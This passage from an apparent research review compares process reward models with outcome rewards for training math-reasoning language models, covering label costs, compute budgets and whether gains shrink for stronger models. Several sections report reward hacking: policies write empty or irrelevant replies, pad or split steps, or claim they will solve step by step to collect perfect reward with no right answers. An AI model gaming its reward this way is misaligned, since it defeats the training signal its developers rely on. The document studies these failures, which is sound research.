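Delta and the minimum still score the trivial solution slightly higher until the final answer's correctness is included. Clip does too if the threshold is 0.95, because each useful step then loses 0.05. None of these corrections helps the PRM detect a needless step, but they stop the policy from increasing its reward by writing longer solutions. The answer check then determines which of the two solutions scores higher.

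The product is higher for the useful solution even without the answer check, because every extra step lowers it. The same PRM scores can therefore rank these two solutions correctly and still train a policy to write the wrong one.

Delta also removes the scores of later steps from a step's return, leaving only the step's own score and the success reward. This is close to MONA's rule, except that the step still gets credit for the final result.

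Clip and Delta together prevented the collapse, and Gao and colleagues' small model reached 31.4%, compared with 30.6% for success rewards alone. They repeated the comparison on five more Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. When each model gave its most likely answer, the corrected step scores raised accuracy on MATH by up to 0.9 points for five of the six models and lowered it by 0.4 points for the other. When the models sampled their answers at random, accuracy rose for all six, by between 0.4 and 1.8 points.

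Normalizing the scores was less successful. When Gao and colleagues used the group-normalized step scores from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), accuracy fell from 29.7% after two passes through the data to 12.4% after five. Dividing each solution's total score by its number of steps didn't solve the problem either, because a solution that repeated its last sentence often enough could still score higher than the original.

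### Training on step scores alone

PURE is the best test of whether gains in ranking carry over to training, because Cheng and colleagues measured the same PRM, trained on PRM800K, in both uses. Using it to choose among 1,024 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave 62.6% accuracy on MATH, compared with 57.4% for majority voting.

When the summed scores of the process reward model (PRM) were the training reward, the policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, collapsed almost at once, at update 25. By update 80, its average on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. The PRM scored the planning at the start of a solution higher than the calculations that followed, so the policy learned to plan without solving the problem.

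PURE uses the minimum instead. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and the steps after it get nothing. This resembles how people already used PRMs for ranking, but it gives up some of the credit assignment that step labels were meant to provide. In solution A to the pencil problem, steps 1 and 2 are sound but would get step 3's low score. PURE reduces this problem somewhat by using an average weighted heavily towards low scores, and in one example from training it penalized the first mistake most.

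Cheng and colleagues then trained three base models with each kind of reward. These are averages over the five benchmarks, in per cent.

| Base model | Before training | PRM only | Verifiable reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

A policy trained only on step scores did about as well as one trained only on final answers. However, the scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, and every PRM-only run eventually ended in reward hacking. At update 270 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the share of right answers fell sharply while the PRM's reward kept rising. Stopping in time is hard without an answer key, which PRM-only training was supposed to make unnecessary.

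By then the policy was writing replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The PRM reads from left to right, so it scores a harmless opening before it can detect that no solution follows. In another variant, the trainer compared each solution with the average step score of the others, which penalized solutions with more steps. The policy began putting everything into one long step, and the PRM could no longer check the reasoning piece by piece.

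Taking the minimum does not always prevent this kind of failure. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on competition problems, using the minimum score from a Qwen PRM as the reward. Within 100 updates, the policy was getting a perfect reward with no right answers, by writing only that it would solve the problem step by step.

Step rewards that don't come from a learned model may be harder to exploit. Palandye and colleagues rewarded the fraction of steps whose calculations matched a worked solution and penalized solutions much longer than the worked one, so writing more steps didn't by itself raise the reward. However, their ten-point gain over answer rewards comes from one training run per condition, and the method needs a worked solution to every problem.

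### Better error-finders and better rewards

If ranking is a poor guide to training, skill at finding mistakes might be a better one. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) provide a test in *ScalePRM*, where they trained one PRM to label each step as correct or incorrect and another to write an explanation before each label. On ProcessBench, a benchmark that asks for the first wrong step in a solution, the PRM without explanations scored 67.5 and the one with explanations scored 65.7.

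The order was reversed in training. Rahman and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter policy reached 34.0% accuracy on three benchmarks when trained with the PRM without explanations, and 41.1% with the PRM with explanations. Training with an ORM gave 33.5%, and checking against the true answers gave about 38%. The PRM with explanations is also ahead in the paper's other figures, but the size of its lead is doubtful, because those figures give averages of 45.1% for it and 42.1% for the other PRM on the same benchmarks.

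Both of these runs used the PRM in an unusual way. It checked the steps and then gave a verdict on the whole solution, and the policy's only reward was that verdict, a single number per solution, as under outcome supervision. The result is therefore good evidence that a judge should check steps before deciding, but it is only weak evidence that the policy needs a separate reward for each step.

When Rahman and colleagues did pass step scores to the policy, the effect depended heavily on the formula. A reward weighted 60% on the verdict and 40% on the share of correct steps did worst, because the policy split simple operations into many tiny correct steps. When a formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the policy did the opposite and put its whole solution into one step. The best version, at 44.0%, used the step labels only as a filter. It rewarded correct steps in solutions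 that did better than average, penalized incorrect steps in solutions that did worse, and ignored all other steps.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that developers should judge PRMs by how they affect a policy in training, since that is mainly where people use them. This takes more resources than a ranking test, but the results from PURE and ScalePRM suggest that ranking tests can mislead.

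### Adding step scores to an answer check

Many recent methods keep the verifiable reward and add a signal about the steps. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the main challenge as using step scores without losing the reliability of the answer check. One of the simplest ways to do this, proposed in *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), is to use the PRM's scores only to find the first mistake in a failed solution.

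The method gives every step in a solution with a right answer a reward of 1, as usual. In a wrong solution, the steps before the first mistake get 0.5 and the rest get 0. Suppose every sampled solution to the pencil problem is like solution A, with five steps of equal length, of which only the first two are sound. Outcome rewards would give the policy no training signal, because every solution gets 0. Under the new rule each solution averages 0.2, so the first two steps have an advantage of 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3 and the last three have 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, and the policy learns to keep the good start and change what follows.

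Liu and colleagues found that 88% of failed solutions had at least one correct step before the first mistake. They also took competition problems that a model had failed in all 32 attempts and let it continue 32 times from the correct beginning of each attempt. The model solved 8 of the benchmark's 30 problems this way, but it had up to 1,024 further attempts at each problem.

The first version of this method also led to reward hacking, since the policy could collect more reward by splitting its work before a mistake into more steps. Liu and colleagues fixed this by not rewarding the last part of that work.

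The following table compares outcome rewards alone with outcome rewards plus a step signal. The benchmarks differ, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Source and policy | Step signal | Outcome only (%) | With step signal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 1.5B | PRM scores, summed | 30.6 | 11.2 |
| Gao and colleagues, 1.5B | PRM scores, Clip and Delta | 30.6 | 31.4 |
| Cheng and colleagues, 7B (math model) | lowest PRM score | 48.3 | 53.3 |
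| Liu and colleagues, 8B | average PRM score | 36.6 | 35.2 |
| Liu and colleagues, 8B | first mistake only | 36.6 | 38.0 |
| Palandye and colleagues, 0.5B | matched steps, 10% weight | 53.8 | 49.3 |
| Palandye and colleagues, 0.5B | matched steps, 90% weight | 53.8 | 61.1 |

One benchmark, AMC23, accounts for 4.5 points of the 5-point gain in PURE, which looks like the strongest result for a model of useful size. AMC23 has 40 problems, of which the combined run solved 33 and the answer-only run 24. On the other four benchmarks, the combined run led by only 0.6 points on average. The gains of 3.8 and 2.7 points on the other two base models don't depend on AMC23 in this way, so there is probably a real effect of a few points.

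The combined run's result is also impressive because the run had known answers for only a tenth of its problems, and checking those was enough to prevent the reward hacking that ended the PRM-only runs. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight on the PRM, another run collapsed within five updates. The policy had begun to write long, repetitive solutions that happened to end in the right answer, and neither the answer check nor the PRM penalized them.

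Liu and colleagues' method gained 1.7 and 1.9 points on two 4-billion-parameter models, the most consistent results in the table. They also measured how often at least one of 128 attempts at a competition problem succeeds, and their method beat outcome rewards by 2.5 to 6.6 points. This suggests that the step signal widened the range of problems the policies could solve, not just their reliability on problems they could already solve. The method doesn't address trace errors, because it never applies the PRM to a solution whose answer is right, so solution B would still get full reward.

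Palandye and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. Accuracy fell from 53.8% to 49.3% when steps counted for 10% of the reward, then rose to 57.4% at 50% and 61.1% at 90%. They suspect that the two reward signals conflict at low weights. With one run per setting, chance could also explain the dip.

### Rewarding progress instead of correctness

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) attributed the earlier disappointing results to what the step scores measured. They reported that PRMs with automatic labels had improved on ORMs by only 1–2% in training, citing *DeepSeekMath* as their example. They proposed rewarding each step by its advantage, which is how much the step changes the chance of success. A separate policy, which they call the prover, would estimate that chance by finishing the solution many times. Trivial steps like the ten in the earlier example would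 then receive almost no reward, however many the policy added.

The benefit to training depends heavily on the choice of prover. If the prover is the policy itself, the expected update is the same as with outcome rewards alone, since ordinary reinforcement learning already credits steps in this way. A very strong prover can succeed from any partial solution and a very weak one fails from all of them, so in both cases no step changes the prover's chances. The most useful prover is somewhere in between, and Setlur and colleagues found that it can even be weaker than the policy it helps to train.

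The experiments used Google's Gemma 2 models, which range from 2 to 27 billion parameters. Adding progress rewards gave more than 6% higher accuracy than training on an ORM, and the policy learned as much from a fifth to a sixth as many samples. These are large gains, although training a model to predict the prover's chances of success takes extra samples.

The result supports giving credit step by step, but not necessarily process supervision as OpenAI meant it. Setlur and colleagues explicitly reject the idea that a step's reward should reflect its correctness, because a policy may have to write trivial or even wrong steps on the way to a solution. The false division in solution B would count as progress under their reward, as it would under the advantages that Jia and colleagues studied. If rewards like these add capability, that is little evidence about whether rewarding reasoning that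 people endorse would add it too.

The same applies to PRIME, a 2025 method from Ganqu Cui and colleagues. It builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which showed how to get step scores out of an ORM. *Free Process Rewards* defines the ORM's score for a solution as the logarithm of a ratio, the probability that the reward model assigns to the text divided by the probability that a reference model assigns to it. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so this logarithm is a sum with one term per token, and each term can serve as that token's score. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later additions, PRIME keeps updating this reward model from outcome labels during training and adds its scores to the outcome rewards.

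In other groups' comparisons, PRIME's final accuracy is close to that of models trained with outcome rewards alone. Cheng and colleagues report an average of 48.9% for PRIME's 7-billion-parameter model and 48.3% for a model they trained from the same base with outcome rewards. On a slightly different set of tests, Rahman and colleagues report 43.6% for PRIME and 43.9% for outcome rewards. The models had different training data, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the step scores, but they don't suggest a large one.

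### Learning speed and final accuracy

A method can make a model learn faster per update without making it better in the end, and some of the disagreement comes from confusing the two. In PURE, the runs with dense rewards from a PRM needed about 30% as many updates as the answer-only run to reach the same accuracy on 500 MATH problems. But the PRM-only run finished only one point ahead of the answer-only run on average.

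Comparing methods by number of updates also favours step rewards, because it ignores how much computation each update takes. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in 1,668 training runs on six small models. They calculated step rewards without a learned PRM by cutting each solution at five points, sampling four continuations from each cut, and crediting each segment with the change in the share of continuations that reached the right answer. They compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on both this reward and the outcome reward with one trained on the outcome reward alone.

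| Held equal | Lead of the step reward (points) | Tax T |
|---|---|---|
| Number of updates | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Training time | −7.8 | +7.8 |
| Generated tokens | −14.3 | +14.3 |

The sign of T changes with the budget. The same budget allowed 584 ordinary updates but only 50 with step rewards, because the continuations used 91% of all generated tokens.

The small gain per update fits Setlur and colleagues' analysis, in which a reward that estimates the policy's own chances of success mostly repeats what outcome rewards already provide, with less noise. Singh and colleagues tested this kind of step reward, so their result doesn't rule out larger gains from a well-chosen prover or from human labels.

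A further experiment used a higher learning rate and varied the weight on the step reward. Accuracy stayed within 3 points of outcome-only training at low weights but was 12.4 points lower at a high weight. The step scores came from checked answers rather than from a model that the policy could fool, so the usual kind of reward hacking can't easily explain the drop. The solutions hardly changed in length, and the updates still pointed in nearly the same direction as an independent estimate of how to improve accuracy. But the policy became much more random and moved far from its starting point. Even accurate step scores can therefore lower accuracy if training weights them too heavily.

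Singh and colleagues also made 43 runs with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and no version of the step reward beat the average gain from outcome rewards. The step signal did help Liu and colleagues' larger, 8-billion-parameter policy, though each update took about 1.1 times as long as usual. The signal probably explains this difference more than model size does. Liu and colleagues used a PRM trained to find mistakes, and only where the answer check had already found a failure.

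No developer seems to have published a matched comparison on a model anywhere near R1-Zero's 671 billion parameters. Extrapolating from small models is risky because DeepSeek found that outcome training works much better on larger ones.

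## What step labels and step scoring cost

A gain in accuracy counts as a negative tax only if the methods being compared have the same budget. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the sign of T depended on the choice of budget. A developer who wants step scores must pay for the labels, for training a scorer on them, and for running the scorer, both during policy training and when people use the model.

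### Labels from people

Outcome labels take very little writing. Uesato and colleagues put them at 1 to 4 tokens per question, because a person only has to write down the answer, while a worked solution takes hundreds of tokens. For their 7,118 training problems, that is at most about 28,000 tokens for the answers and more than a million for worked solutions.

Labelling a model's steps takes less writing than producing a worked solution, but it takes a lot of reading. DeepMind's labellers compared each solution with a reference and looked for the first major mistake. Finding that mistake determined the label of every step, so the 1,560 solutions in the final dataset yielded 9,856 step labels. The number of step labels can therefore overstate the work involved. But it also leaves out the work on data the researchers discarded, about 20% of the total, because a labeller disagreed with others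 too often or a problem was ambiguous.

OpenAI lost a slightly larger share of its labels. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, but only about 800,000 remained in PRM800K after they removed the quality-control questions and the steps that labellers couldn't judge. The early phase was particularly wasteful and supplied only 5% of the dataset. Labellers chose among several versions of each step and spent much of their time on long, repetitive solutions. In the second phase, they marked finished solutions instead. Each of its ten rounds included 10 to 20 quality-control questions, and the researchers dropped labellers whose work declined too much.

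Lightman and colleagues estimate that labelling is about 2.6 times as efficient when most of the solutions shown to labellers are wrong ones that a PRM rates highly. The estimate comes from small models, with labels from a large PRM instead of people. A small PRM scored 1,000 solutions to each problem, and the wrong ones it rated highest made up 80% of each training set. The model trained on the largest set performed slightly below the trend. The method also replaces some human labelling with computation, because a developer has to generate and score many solutions that nobody will label.

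### Labels from completions

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) labelled steps without human labellers. They gave a second model, the completer, a solution up to a certain step and had it finish the solution several times. A program then compared the final answers with the known one. Their "hard" rule labels a step correct if at least one completion reaches the right answer, while their "soft" rule uses the share of completions that do. They labelled about 440,000 solutions with eight completions per step.

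For a solution with ten steps, eight completions from each step make 80 completions. They get shorter along the way, since a completion from step 1 has nine steps left to write and one from step 9 has only one. Altogether the completer writes

8 × (9 + 8 + … + 1) = 360 steps

which is as much text as 36 full solutions. An outcome label for the same solution takes one comparison. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that completions need a lot of computing power, but say the cost is still far below that of human labelling.

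Math-Shepherd trained a PRM and an ORM on the same solutions, then used each to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The model trained with the PRM scored 84.1% on GSM8K and 33.0% on MATH, about two points higher on each than the 81.8% and 31.3% reached with the ORM. With equal compute, the ORM could have been trained on about 37 times as many solutions, which might have closed the gap.

In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduce OmegaPRM, which locates the first mistake with far fewer completions. They assume that once a solution contains a mistake, no completion will reach the right answer. The search can therefore start in the middle of a failed solution. If any completion from there succeeds, the mistake must come later, and if none does, it must come earlier. The search then repeats this test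 at the middle of the remaining part. At eight completions per test, ten steps need at most four tests, or 32 completions instead of 80, and a hundred steps need at most seven, or 56 completions instead of 800.

OmegaPRM also saves every completion and searches the failed ones for mistakes. With the same compute, Luo and colleagues got 15 million labels this way, 75 times the 200,000 they got by testing every step. They cut solutions into about 16 pieces, so repeated halving reduces the number of tests only about fourfold, and most of the difference presumably comes from reusing completions. But many of the reused solutions share their opening steps, so a PRM probably learns less from these labels than it would from 15 million labels on unrelated solutions.

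Luo and colleagues report that their method raised a Gemini Pro model's accuracy from 51% to 69.4% on the 500 MATH problems. The PRM added only 2.2 points over majority voting on the same 64 samples, which reached 67.2%. Both labelling methods also need a known answer to every question, so they don't help where a program can't check results.

### Noise in machine labels

Completions test whether a step can still lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. A strong completer may recover from a mistake, and a weak one may fail even after a correct step. Under the hard rule, a step passes if any completion reaches the right answer, so adding completions makes a mistake more likely to pass. If the completer recovers from a mistake 5% of the time, that mistake has a 19% chance of passing with four completions and a 34% chance with eight.

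Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps by hand and found that the hard labels were right 86% of the time with four completions, and less often with more. That is fairly good, but the labels in their dataset may be less accurate. The 86% comes from a completer with 70 billion parameters, whereas the dataset's labels came from a 7-billion-parameter model with eight completions per step.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team compared sources of labels more directly in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained PRMs on four sets of labels, then used ProcessBench to test how well each PRM found mistakes. They also tested how well each PRM chose among eight solutions, measured by average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

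| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench score | Accuracy, best of 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Completions, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| 72-billion-parameter model as judge, same data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels were by far the best for training a PRM to find mistakes, even though there were fewer of them than of any other kind. They gave no advantage in reranking, where none of the four PRMs matched the 66.2% that majority voting scored without any labels. Expensive human labels therefore seem worth buying for a PRM that has to find mistakes, but not for one that only has to rerank eight solutions from a model like this.

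Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping only the samples where completions and the judge identified the same first mistake, which was about 40% of them. A PRM trained on these samples found mistakes much better than one trained on all the completion labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Adding completions to the judge therefore reduced the training data needed in this test, but didn't produce a better PRM. A judge is also likely to take less compute than completions, because it reads each solution once and doesn't require generating 36 solutions' worth of new text.

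Label noise affects some kinds of PRM more than others. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, flipped some of PRM800K's labels at random. A PRM that only outputs scores was very sensitive to the flipped labels, while one that writes out its checks was more robust.

### Fewer labels, longer checks

PRMs that write out their checks can also learn from far fewer labels. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) started with models that could already reason at length. They had one of these, QwQ-32B-Preview, check PRM800K solutions step by step, and kept 1,000 checks whose verdicts matched the human label on every step. Fine-tuning on these checks, which used only about 8,000 step labels, produced ThinkPRM. On ProcessBench, it beat a classifier trained from the same base model on 712,000 labels.

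The few remaining step labels still mattered. Khalifa and colleagues found that a PRM trained on 128,000 checks selected only for a correct final verdict was clearly worse than one trained on 65,000 checks that matched the step labels. Rahman and colleagues trained the PRMs in *ScalePRM* without ground-truth labels, using more compute for verification instead.

ThinkPRM mostly moves the cost from labelling to use. It usually generates 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to check a solution, and the developer pays for them each time. It also depends on a base model that someone has already trained to reason, at considerable expense.

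### Training and running the scorer

Training the scorer can be the smallest expense. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned their largest PRM, which has 32 billion parameters, in 4.5 hours on a single A100 GPU.

Training the PRM once may not be enough, however. Before Wang and colleagues trained their Mistral model, choosing its solutions with their PRM gave 37.3% accuracy on MATH, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. Afterwards the PRM did worse than majority voting, with 41.1% against 42.3%. They think the PRM was no longer good enough for the improved policy. Using a small reward model to save money is also risky, since they found that pairing one with a large policy gave worse results than majority voting.

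During policy training, a scorer that only outputs numbers adds fairly little compute. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six more. A PRM of the same size uses another two to process each token, which adds about a quarter to the total. The increase in time can be smaller because the PRM processes a whole solution at once instead of generating it token by token. Estimating step rewards from fresh continuations, as Singh and colleagues did, takes far more compute.

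Lee and colleagues timed four kinds of scorer on the same short solutions. The last column roughly estimates how long each scorer, at its measured speed, would take to score 5.3 million solutions, the number in R1-Zero's training run.

| Scorer | Seconds per solution | 5.3 million solutions |
|---|---|---|
| ORM, score only | 0.0005 | 44 minutes |
| PRM, score only | 0.0005 | 44 minutes |
| ORM, written check | 0.0571 | 84 hours |
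| PRM, written check | 0.0306 | 45 hours |

R1-Zero's solutions were much longer, so the real times would be longer too. The comparison within the table is more reliable. Scoring steps takes no longer than scoring outcomes when neither model writes anything, and writing out the checks takes roughly 60 to 110 times as long. The PRM that writes is faster than the ORM that writes because it stops at the first mistake.

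### More solutions or more checks

Since written checks are so expensive, a developer might do better to spend the money on more solutions and take a majority vote. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, tested this at equal compute. In their setup, the same model writes S solutions and then V checks of each one, and the solution with the best average verdict wins. If a check is λ times as long as a solution, the total cost in units of one solution is

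S × (1 + λV)

Majority voting needs no checks, so it costs S.

With 32 checks per solution, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions but about 16 times as much compute. Singhi and colleagues allowed each check to be twice as long as a solution, so generating and checking a solution took 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 times as much compute as generating the solution alone. Other mixes of solutions and checks took less compute, but checking still needed 8 times as much as majority voting to match it, and far more to beat it.

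| Model | Test | Compute to match majority voting | Compute for the gain shown | Gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B, trained to check | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8 |
| Qwen, 7B, trained to check | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4 |
| Llama, 70B | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7 |
| QwQ, 32B | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5 |

These gains are small for the compute used, and the tests were small too. Singhi and colleagues used 128 problems from MATH, so 3.8% is about five problems. Checking was most useful on the hardest level of MATH, where it solved up to 30% more problems than majority voting. It also becomes more worthwhile as compute budgets grow, because the 8-billion-parameter model's majority vote stopped improving at around 128 solutions. Even then, the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks per solution. For ten times the compute, the fitted trend recommends about 3.7 times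 as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

The checkers in this experiment gave one verdict per solution, so it didn't directly test process supervision. The result still casts doubt on PRMs like ThinkPRM, which write checks of similar length or longer. Khalifa and colleagues believe the gains justify the extra compute, but they compared ThinkPRM with majority voting using the same number of solutions rather than the same amount of compute.

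The compute used for scoring is much less of a problem for OpenAI's PRM, which only outputs scores. Even if reading a solution took as much compute as writing it, scoring would only double the total. With equal compute, majority voting could then use 3,720 solutions per problem instead of the PRM's 1,860. Doubling such a large sample would probably improve majority voting very little, so most of the PRM's 8.6-point lead should remain.

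### The same gain under different budgets

An example with invented figures shows how the same gain in accuracy can count as either a negative or a positive tax. A PRM and an ORM of the same size each choose among 64 solutions per question, and the PRM gets 74% right while the ORM gets 70%. Both were trained on 100,000 ten-step solutions. The ORM's labels add nothing to its budget, and its accuracy rises by 2 points each time its number of samples doubles. To make the budgets equal, the ORM gets extra samples to match whatever the PRM uses for labels and checks. The budgets are measured in written solutions and leave out the small amount of compute needed to score without written checks.

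| What the process method pays for | Extra cost per question | Samples for the outcome method | Outcome score (%) | Tax T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 | 64 | 70.0 | −4.0 |
| Completion labels, spread over 1,000,000 questions | 3.6 | 68 | 70.2 | −3.8 |
| Completion labels, spread over 10,000 questions | 360 | 424 | 75.5 | +1.5 |
| The same labels at 1/75 of the cost, 10,000 questions | 4.8 | 69 | 70.2 | −3.8 |
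| Eight written checks per solution, each twice its length | 1,024 | 1,088 | 78.2 | +4.2 |

Labels are a one-time cost, so their cost per question falls as the system is used more. Written checks add a new cost with every question, so their cost per question stays the same.

The same reasoning limits what human labels may cost. The outcome method makes up 4 points by doubling its samples twice, which takes 192 extra solutions per question. Over a million questions, that is 192 million extra solutions, or 1,920 for each of the 100,000 solutions that need human labels. T is negative if paying someone to label one solution costs less than the compute to generate 1,920. Over 10,000 questions, the limit falls to about 19 solutions per label, which is less than the 36 that completions need.

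All this assumes that the outcome method's accuracy keeps rising with extra samples. If it stops rising at 128 samples, it never gets above 72%, and T stays at −2 or below no matter how much the labels cost. The exception is if the developer has a better way to spend the money, such as training the policy for longer.

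## Whether the advantage shrinks as models get stronger

Spending the money on longer training produces a stronger policy, which may gain less from step scores than a weak one would. This could happen for three reasons, each with a different remedy. If the policy already solves nearly every problem on the test, there is little left to gain, and the remedy is a harder test. If the policy judges reasoning steps better than the PRM does, it can check its own work. If the PRM scores the policy's long solutions inaccurately because it was trained on short ones, it can be trained on long reasoning.

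### Room for improvement on the test

If a policy solves 95% of a test, no reranker can add more than 5 points. In OpenAI's comparison, majority voting solved 69.6% of the 500 MATH problems, and the PRM gained 8.6 of the remaining 30.4 points, or 28%. R1-Zero solved 95.9% of the same problems with one attempt at each. A PRM that removed the same share of R1-Zero's errors would add only 1.2 points. Its lead would shrink from 43 problems to six, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

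The limit is usually lower still, because a reranker can only pick a right answer that the policy has written. The most it can add to majority voting is

share of problems with a right answer in the pool − accuracy of majority voting

Several of the tests used in this debate now leave strong models little room to improve. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), a survey, reports that GSM8K and MATH no longer separate the stronger reasoning models. AIME 2024 reached the same point in 2025, when GPT-5 Pro scored above 96.5% (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, *Hard2Verify*, 2025). Newer editions aren't much better, since an open Qwen model with only 30 billion parameters solves 86.7% of AIME 2026. Many researchers avoid the ceiling by testing a PRM with a weak policy, but the results then tell us little about strong policies.

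### Policies that judge steps better than the PRM

ProcessBench measures step judgement directly, by asking a judge for the first wrong step in a solution, if there is one. For solutions A and B to the pencil problem, the right response is step 3. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections. The score, called F1, is

2ab / (a + b)

where a is the judge's accuracy on solutions with a mistake and b its accuracy on solutions without one. A judge that approves everything has a = 0 and scores 0, however many sound solutions it approves. One small Qwen model approved every sound GSM8K solution but located only 15.5% of the mistakes, for an F1 of 26.8.

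Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, prompted R1 and Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B to act as judges. R1 averaged 83.5 and QwQ 83.7, while the best trained PRM, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged 78.3. Feng and colleagues attribute the reasoning models' higher scores to reinforcement learning on problem-solving, since neither had learned from step labels. Size can't fully explain the gap, because QwQ is less than half as large as the PRM. But both reasoning models write out their checks, whereas the PRM only outputs scores, and that could account for much of the difference.

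The reasoning models could also correctly judge solutions to many problems they couldn't solve. QwQ was right about 83% of the solutions to problems it could solve and 72% of the solutions to problems it couldn't. An ordinary Qwen model of the same size was right about 73% and 31%. This matters because a judge is most useful on the problems the policy gets wrong.

Feng and colleagues then had the 72-billion-parameter PRM choose among each model's solutions to competition problems. They also had each model score its own solutions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with 64 solutions per problem. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad.

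| Policy and test | Majority voting | PRM | Self-scoring | Right answer in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| QwQ-32B, CNMO 2024 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.4 |
| R1, AIME 2024 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| R1, AIME 2025 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 93.3 |
| R1, CNMO 2024 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.9 |

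The PRM matched majority voting exactly in every row. With 8, 16 or 32 solutions, it sometimes got one more problem right than majority voting, and more often one fewer. In OpenAI's experiment the PRM's lead grew with the number of samples, but there is no sign of that here.

AIME and CNMO are very small tests, however. AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and each CNMO problem is worth 5.6. Even a lead as large as OpenAI's 8.6 points over majority voting would equal only two or three AIME problems. Feng and colleagues also tried only one PRM, so a different one might have done better.

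On AIME 2025, the PRM had room to improve on majority voting but made no net gain. For both policies, majority voting missed five problems that had a right answer in the pool. Self-scoring gained one problem for QwQ and two for R1. Self-scoring helped in three of the six rows and hurt in none, which suggests that step judgement still has some value for strong policies if the judge is good enough, but the gains are small enough to be luck.

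Self-scoring was also unreliable on the hardest problems. On one CNMO problem, QwQ accepted 55 of its 64 solutions as correct, but only 2 of those were. Since 3 of the 64 were right, choosing at random would have worked about as well. R1 accepted 39 of its 64 solutions to the same problem, and 10 of those were right. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger solvers judge themselves more reliably. But 19 of R1's 64 solutions were right, so choosing at random would again have worked about as well.

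Their figures for all the hard problems are slightly more encouraging. About 3.4% of the solutions that QwQ accepted were right, compared with 2.3% of all the solutions it wrote. For R1, the figures were 18% and 12%. For both models, accepted solutions were right about one and a half times as often as solutions overall.

### Whether outcome training also teaches step judgement

If outcome training makes a policy a better judge of steps, stronger policies get this ability without step labels. As Feng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on final answers alone, its ProcessBench scores rose together with its accuracy. The ProcessBench scores on GSM8K and MATH rose sharply in the first 80 updates, though part of that early rise might just be the base model learning to follow the judging instructions.

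*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* includes a similar test with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that could already follow instructions. Training it to solve problems with rewards only for final answers raised its accuracy on AIME 2026 from 53.3% to 55.8%, while its ProcessBench score fell from 63.8 to 62.8. So better problem-solving doesn't always bring better step judgement.

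The paper's method, TIPS, worked much better because it trains the model as a judge. The model checks a solution step by step and is rewarded for correctly predicting whether the final answer is right. Training on just 3,200 labelled solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2, above R1 and every trained PRM in the comparison. The model's own problem-solving barely improved, with accuracy on AIME 2026 rising from 80.0% to 80.8%.

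Two annotators also reviewed 60 verdicts from a somewhat weaker TIPS model. The model had correctly identified the first mistake, or that there was none, in 47 of them, and had correctly explained 38 of those 47.

But TIPS depends on a model that can already reason well. When the researchers trained an older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with TIPS, it quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. It had probably learned to guess whether a solution was wrong without finding the mistake. A related model that had learned from R1's solutions improved at both tasks. The researchers suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the model's responses start to get shorter.

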